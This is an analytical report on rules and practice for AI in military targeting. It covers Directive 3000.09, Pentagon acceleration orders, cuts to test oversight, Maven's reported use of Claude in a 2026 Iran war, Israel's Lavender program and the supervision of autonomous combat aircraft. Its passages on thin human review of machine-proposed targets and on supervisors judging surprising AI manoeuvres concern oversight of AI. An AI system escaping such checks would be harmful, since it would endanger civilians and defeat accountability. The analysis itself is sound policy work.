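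The Pentagon requires inspection where it is possible. Reviewers can read code written by AI, unlike a network's weights. A policy that took effect in September 2026 treats such code as unverified and requires a person to review and approve any AI-made change to safety-critical functions (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*).

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

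The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if software found and ranked them.

Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must try the weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test them again after changes to make sure critical safety features have not degraded. Where appropriate, the technology and its data sources must be transparent to relevant personnel, who must also be able to audit and explain them.

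The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but sets no error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives. Some flexibility is reasonable, since an acceptable error rate for a drone that rams other drones would be far too high for one that attacks vehicles in a town. But the directive leaves each programme to argue for its own threshold.

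The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. One of them, "traceable", requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was built and how it operates, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Engineers could meet this requirement by recording the data, the training and the tests, much as in EASA's learning assurance, even if nobody could explain why the network labelled a particular truck a launcher. Even those records may be difficult to produce for a commercial language model, because the maker usually keeps much of the training data secret.

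Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these approvals when military need is urgent, but the waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing.

The directive has two large exemptions. The first covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects. This seems to include much of what Patriot does in automatic mode, even though Patriot's misclassifications had killed friendly aircrew before the Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012.

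The second exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons. If Maven proposes a target, an officer selects it and a missile destroys it, the missile counts as semi-autonomous. Maven itself is not a weapon, so the directive does not apply to it. It therefore needs no senior review under this rule, although it is perhaps the software with the most influence on what American forces attack.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software from detection to strike should count as a weapon system. This makes sense to me, because a mistake in ranking targets can cause a wrong strike, just as a mistake in a missile's seeker can. But such a broad definition could require three busy officials to review a lot of routine mapping and messaging software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends the narrower change of tightening the existing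 definitions.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text seems to have become public by early December. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would manage the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

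### Britain's rule and the American AI Action Plan

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its equivalent, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, not just in weapons, so it would apply to targeting software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. It puts into practice five principles from 2022, including "understanding", which requires relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in ways for them to do so. The American principle of traceability does not mention outputs. "Appropriately" could mean knowing why the software labelled a particular truck a launcher, or only knowing how often such labels are wrong, and for a large network only the second is feasible.

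The US government also acknowledged the problem in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which stated that the inner workings of the most advanced models are poorly understood and that developers often cannot explain a particular output. The plan said this makes the models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. It recommended research into interpretability, control and robustness, with DARPA in a leading role, but did not recommend that the armed forces wait for the results.

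### The orders to move faster

Six months later, the Pentagon adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" force. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), officials must report every month on how quickly they deploy AI in their main projects. A Barrier Removal Board also meets monthly and can waive requirements that Congress has not written into law, including some for testing and certification. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not law, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, although the Pentagon does not seem to have announced such a waiver.

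The strategy also sets a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The wording requires suppliers to be able to deliver that quickly. It does not order commanders to rely on a month-old model for choosing targets, though critics fear it will have that effect.

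A month is long enough for some tests. A computer can run a model on thousands of stored images in an afternoon. It takes much longer to collect new images in bad weather, have a team try to deceive the model, and observe how tired operators use its advice. These slower tests also matter most for judging whether the results from stored images will hold in war.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous too. He said the Pentagon would treat obstacles such as slow testing and authorisation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He has a point about slowness, since the GAO, Congress's auditor, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget.

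His case can be put as a comparison. Let L be the harm troops suffer each month without a new system, m the number of months that further testing takes, p the chance that testing finds a serious fault, and H the harm that the fault would otherwise cause. Further testing is worthwhile when

p × H > m × L

Suppose a base loses two soldiers a month to drones that a new defence would stop. Twelve more soldiers would die during six more months of testing. If there is a 10% chance that testing finds a fault that would have killed 50 people, testing would save five lives on average, and the commander should use the system now. If the fault would have killed 200 people, testing would save 20 on average and be worth the delay.

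The argument for speed is therefore strongest for defences that troops need immediately. In a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems, for example, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and officials can grant interim approval if testing points to low or manageable risk. In peacetime, L is close to zero for software that picks targets, so there is much less reason to skip testing. Supporters of speed would reply that war can start with little warning, and that troops need time to learn a system before they fight with it.

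GAO's remedy for slow delivery also differs from Hegseth's. In the subtitle of its annual assessment, GAO recommends requiring mature technologies, and in separate work on weapons testing it recommended involving testers in acquisition plans and testing in repeated rounds. If testers find a fault while engineers can still change the design cheaply, the programme may finish sooner.

More pressure will come from the Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon is setting up to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to start operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, officials expect the Defense Secretary to delegate whatever powers he already has.

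### Who is left to do the testing

The Pentagon's independent check on new weapons is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Hegseth reorganised it in May 2025. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to Senator Warren's office (2026), which used GAO's figures, while the number of programmes on the test office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. There were about two programmes for each civilian post before the change and nearly six after it, though some of those posts are administrative and military staff also work there.

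The staff cuts were only one of several reasons the list became shorter, according to GAO (2026), but they also reduced the office's ability to oversee the remaining programmes. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

A small unit teaches Pentagon staff how to apply the department's AI principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports on a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which found that the unit had filled three of its ten authorised posts. GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some for identifying targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their requirements did not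 align with the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are not enough to show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Finding risks may even be a sign of careful work. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because monitoring is how an armed force would discover that its software had started to fail in conditions nobody had tested.

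The June 2026 memorandum includes plans to rebuild some of this capacity. It directs officials to develop standard test methods, a reserve of outside experts and a dedicated AI test range (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*). War on the Rocks objects that the memorandum provides no money and does not make any office responsible for assurance. It also argues that rushed testing can defeat its own purpose, because operators avoid a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. The evidence on operators only partly supports this argument, since people also use systems they distrust when those systems are convenient or their superiors expect it.

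### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Claude inside Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that American forces carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Maven could propose about 5,000 targets a day, far more than American forces struck.

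Officials say that people approved the targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said during the war that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. These statements describe who had the authority to approve a strike, but not how long people spent on each target, what evidence they looked at or how many proposals they rejected.

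High speed does not prove that people checked targets carelessly, because the time available for each target also depends on how many people were checking. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of CSET reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, could match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had roughly 2,000. If 20 people each spent an eight-hour shift only checking targets, they could give 1,000 targets nearly ten minutes each, or 5,000 targets less than two minutes each. The Pentagon has not published how many people checked targets in the Iran war, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

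The best public figures on Maven's accuracy are from 2024. War on the Rocks reports that in evaluations by the same Army corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. An analyst who accepted every answer from Maven would therefore be far less accurate than one who ignored it. If the task were a simple yes-or-no question and Maven's errors were independent of the analyst's, the analyst would be right in about 78% of their disagreements.

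Maven may still have been a good purchase despite those figures, because it can search far more images than analysts have time to look at, and even a mediocre search is useful if a person then examines each result properly. The software has changed since 2024, but the commentary notes that the Pentagon has no independent benchmark to show whether the gap has narrowed, and the older figures measure object identification, not how well Claude ranks targets.

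The same commentary cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading language models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. This is weaker evidence about targeting because the benchmark, published in 2025, tested older models and required them to answer from memory. A targeting system can give a model current reports to work from, though the model may still misread them.

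Formal doctrine is already preparing for less human involvement. In April 2026, during the war or soon after it, the Pentagon approved new targeting principles but did not announce them. Bloomberg found that they describe humans as initiating actions now, and envisage later systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. People would then be doing the kind of monitoring that participants in the complacency experiments did poorly. The doctrine recognises that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

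### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base in Minab, Iran. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to Bloomberg, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. Press coverage soon linked the deaths to the use of AI in targeting.

*The New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. People briefed on the inquiry told the paper that officers had prepared the coordinates from out-of-date intelligence. The school building had once been part of the neighbouring base. This account came from unnamed officials. It does not establish that Maven or Claude selected the school, or that either could have prevented the strike, so the claim that AI caused the deaths remains an allegation.

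If the account is right, opacity need not have played any part. Out-of-date coordinates would mislead a person, a readable program and a neural network equally. The best protection would have been for someone to check the coordinates against a recent image or another source that did not draw on the same database. Software could help by flagging old records, but it could also make the mistake more likely by moving targets to approval too quickly for anyone to check. To tell which happened, investigators would need records of when people opened and approved the target and what was on their screens.

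### What Israeli officers described

The most detailed public account of people approving targets at high speed comes from Israel. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a machine-learning program that scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

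According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and judged it right about 90% of the time. The army then approved Lavender's results for wide use without requiring officers to examine the data behind each one. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts examined each target independently.

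Several insiders gave Abraham consistent accounts, which makes this better evidence than a single leak, but he did not publish records that could settle the dispute. The officers' account also shows that testing alone does not make approval responsible. A random sample of 300 people would measure an accuracy of 90% to within about three and a half percentage points. At that accuracy, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would be wrongly identified. The army would have known roughly how often its system was wrong and approved it anyway. The 20-second check could catch the program's mistake when it had marked a woman, but hardly ever when it had marked a man.

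### Anthropic's objection and officers' warnings

Before the war, Anthropic and the Pentagon were already disputing whether the company could keep the right to restrict Claude's use for domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Only its objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to power such weapons. He accepted that they might eventually be important for defence, and said the company had offered to help make the models more reliable.

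The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide on lawful uses. In its January strategy, it had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days (Defense One, 2026). The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on 1 May it increased the number of companies whose models it allowed on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. The June memorandum required agencies to end contracts with suppliers that restrict how the government uses their technology.

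Elected governments have a good claim to decide how their armed forces fight, and an army could not plan around software whose maker might forbid a lawful mission. The maker may still know more than its customer about how a model fails. MacKenzie's certainty trough suggests taking the maker's doubts seriously, though a company also has its reputation to protect. A contractual ban is a crude response to those doubts because it applies regardless of test results. The two sides could instead have agreed on the test results a model would need before anyone used it in an autonomous weapon. That would require a tester both trusted. War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon now favours suppliers who impose fewer limits just when it is least able to verify their products.

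Some experienced officers shared Anthropic's doubts. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven in its early years, wrote during the dispute that language models were not ready for use in national security, least of all in fully autonomous weapons. He had been on the military's side of a similar dispute in 2018, when Google withdrew from Maven after its employees protested. His warning does not apply to narrower networks that recognise vehicles or fly aircraft.

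### When an aircraft does something unexpected but correct

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing and testing uncrewed jets to fly alongside fighters. The same autonomy software can run on different aircraft. A test pilot describes in War on the Rocks how a single keystroke changed his job from flying the aircraft to supervising it. Pilots learn to treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction, but this software's behaviour can be surprising and still correct, because it can find solutions that nobody anticipated.

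On its first live flight on one of these aircraft, the software had to hold a height and speed and stay inside an area on a map. When it made an inappropriate turn, the pilot commanded a heading the team had planned in advance to reduce the chance of a collision. An expert on the software was also on call. The pilot points out that crews in combat will have neither the controlled conditions nor the expert. He also describes a patrol in which one corner of the area becomes unavailable. A human would adjust the route slightly, but the software might cut across the area to cover more ground. The supervisor would have to decide whether the software had found a better route or malfunctioned.

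A supervisor needs to know whether a surprising manoeuvre is faulty, because most surprising manoeuvres may be sound. Suppose that one manoeuvre in 100 is faulty, and that the supervisor is surprised by 80% of faulty manoeuvres and 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 manoeuvres, 80 would be faulty and surprising, and 495 would be sound but surprising, so a surprising manoeuvre would be faulty only about 14% of the time. If the supervisor can't tell the two kinds apart, intervening at every surprise makes sense only when letting a fault continue is more than about six times as harmful as interrupting a sound manoeuvre. That would be true near another aircraft, but might not be on a patrol in empty airspace.

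A supervisor who has trained with the software is surprised by fewer sound manoeuvres, and so has more reason to act when surprised. If training reduced the share of sound manoeuvres that surprise the supervisor from 5% to 1%, a surprising manoeuvre would be faulty about 45% of the time.

The pilot proposes a manual for supervising such software on any aircraft. It would grade tasks by how hard they are for the software rather than for a person, express risks as probabilities, and account for how much attention the supervisor can spare. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for the programme, but he says none of the existing guidance teaches operators to judge a surprise. He does not want the detail in Directive 3000.09, which he considers too general for it.

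His proposal depends on someone measuring those probabilities, which would change with each software update. A run-time monitor that kept the aircraft inside its area and clear of others could also take some of the burden off the supervisor, who could then accept unexpected behaviour from the software within those limits. The pilot expects the software to eventually handle everything from engine start to landing, except selecting targets and using weapons.
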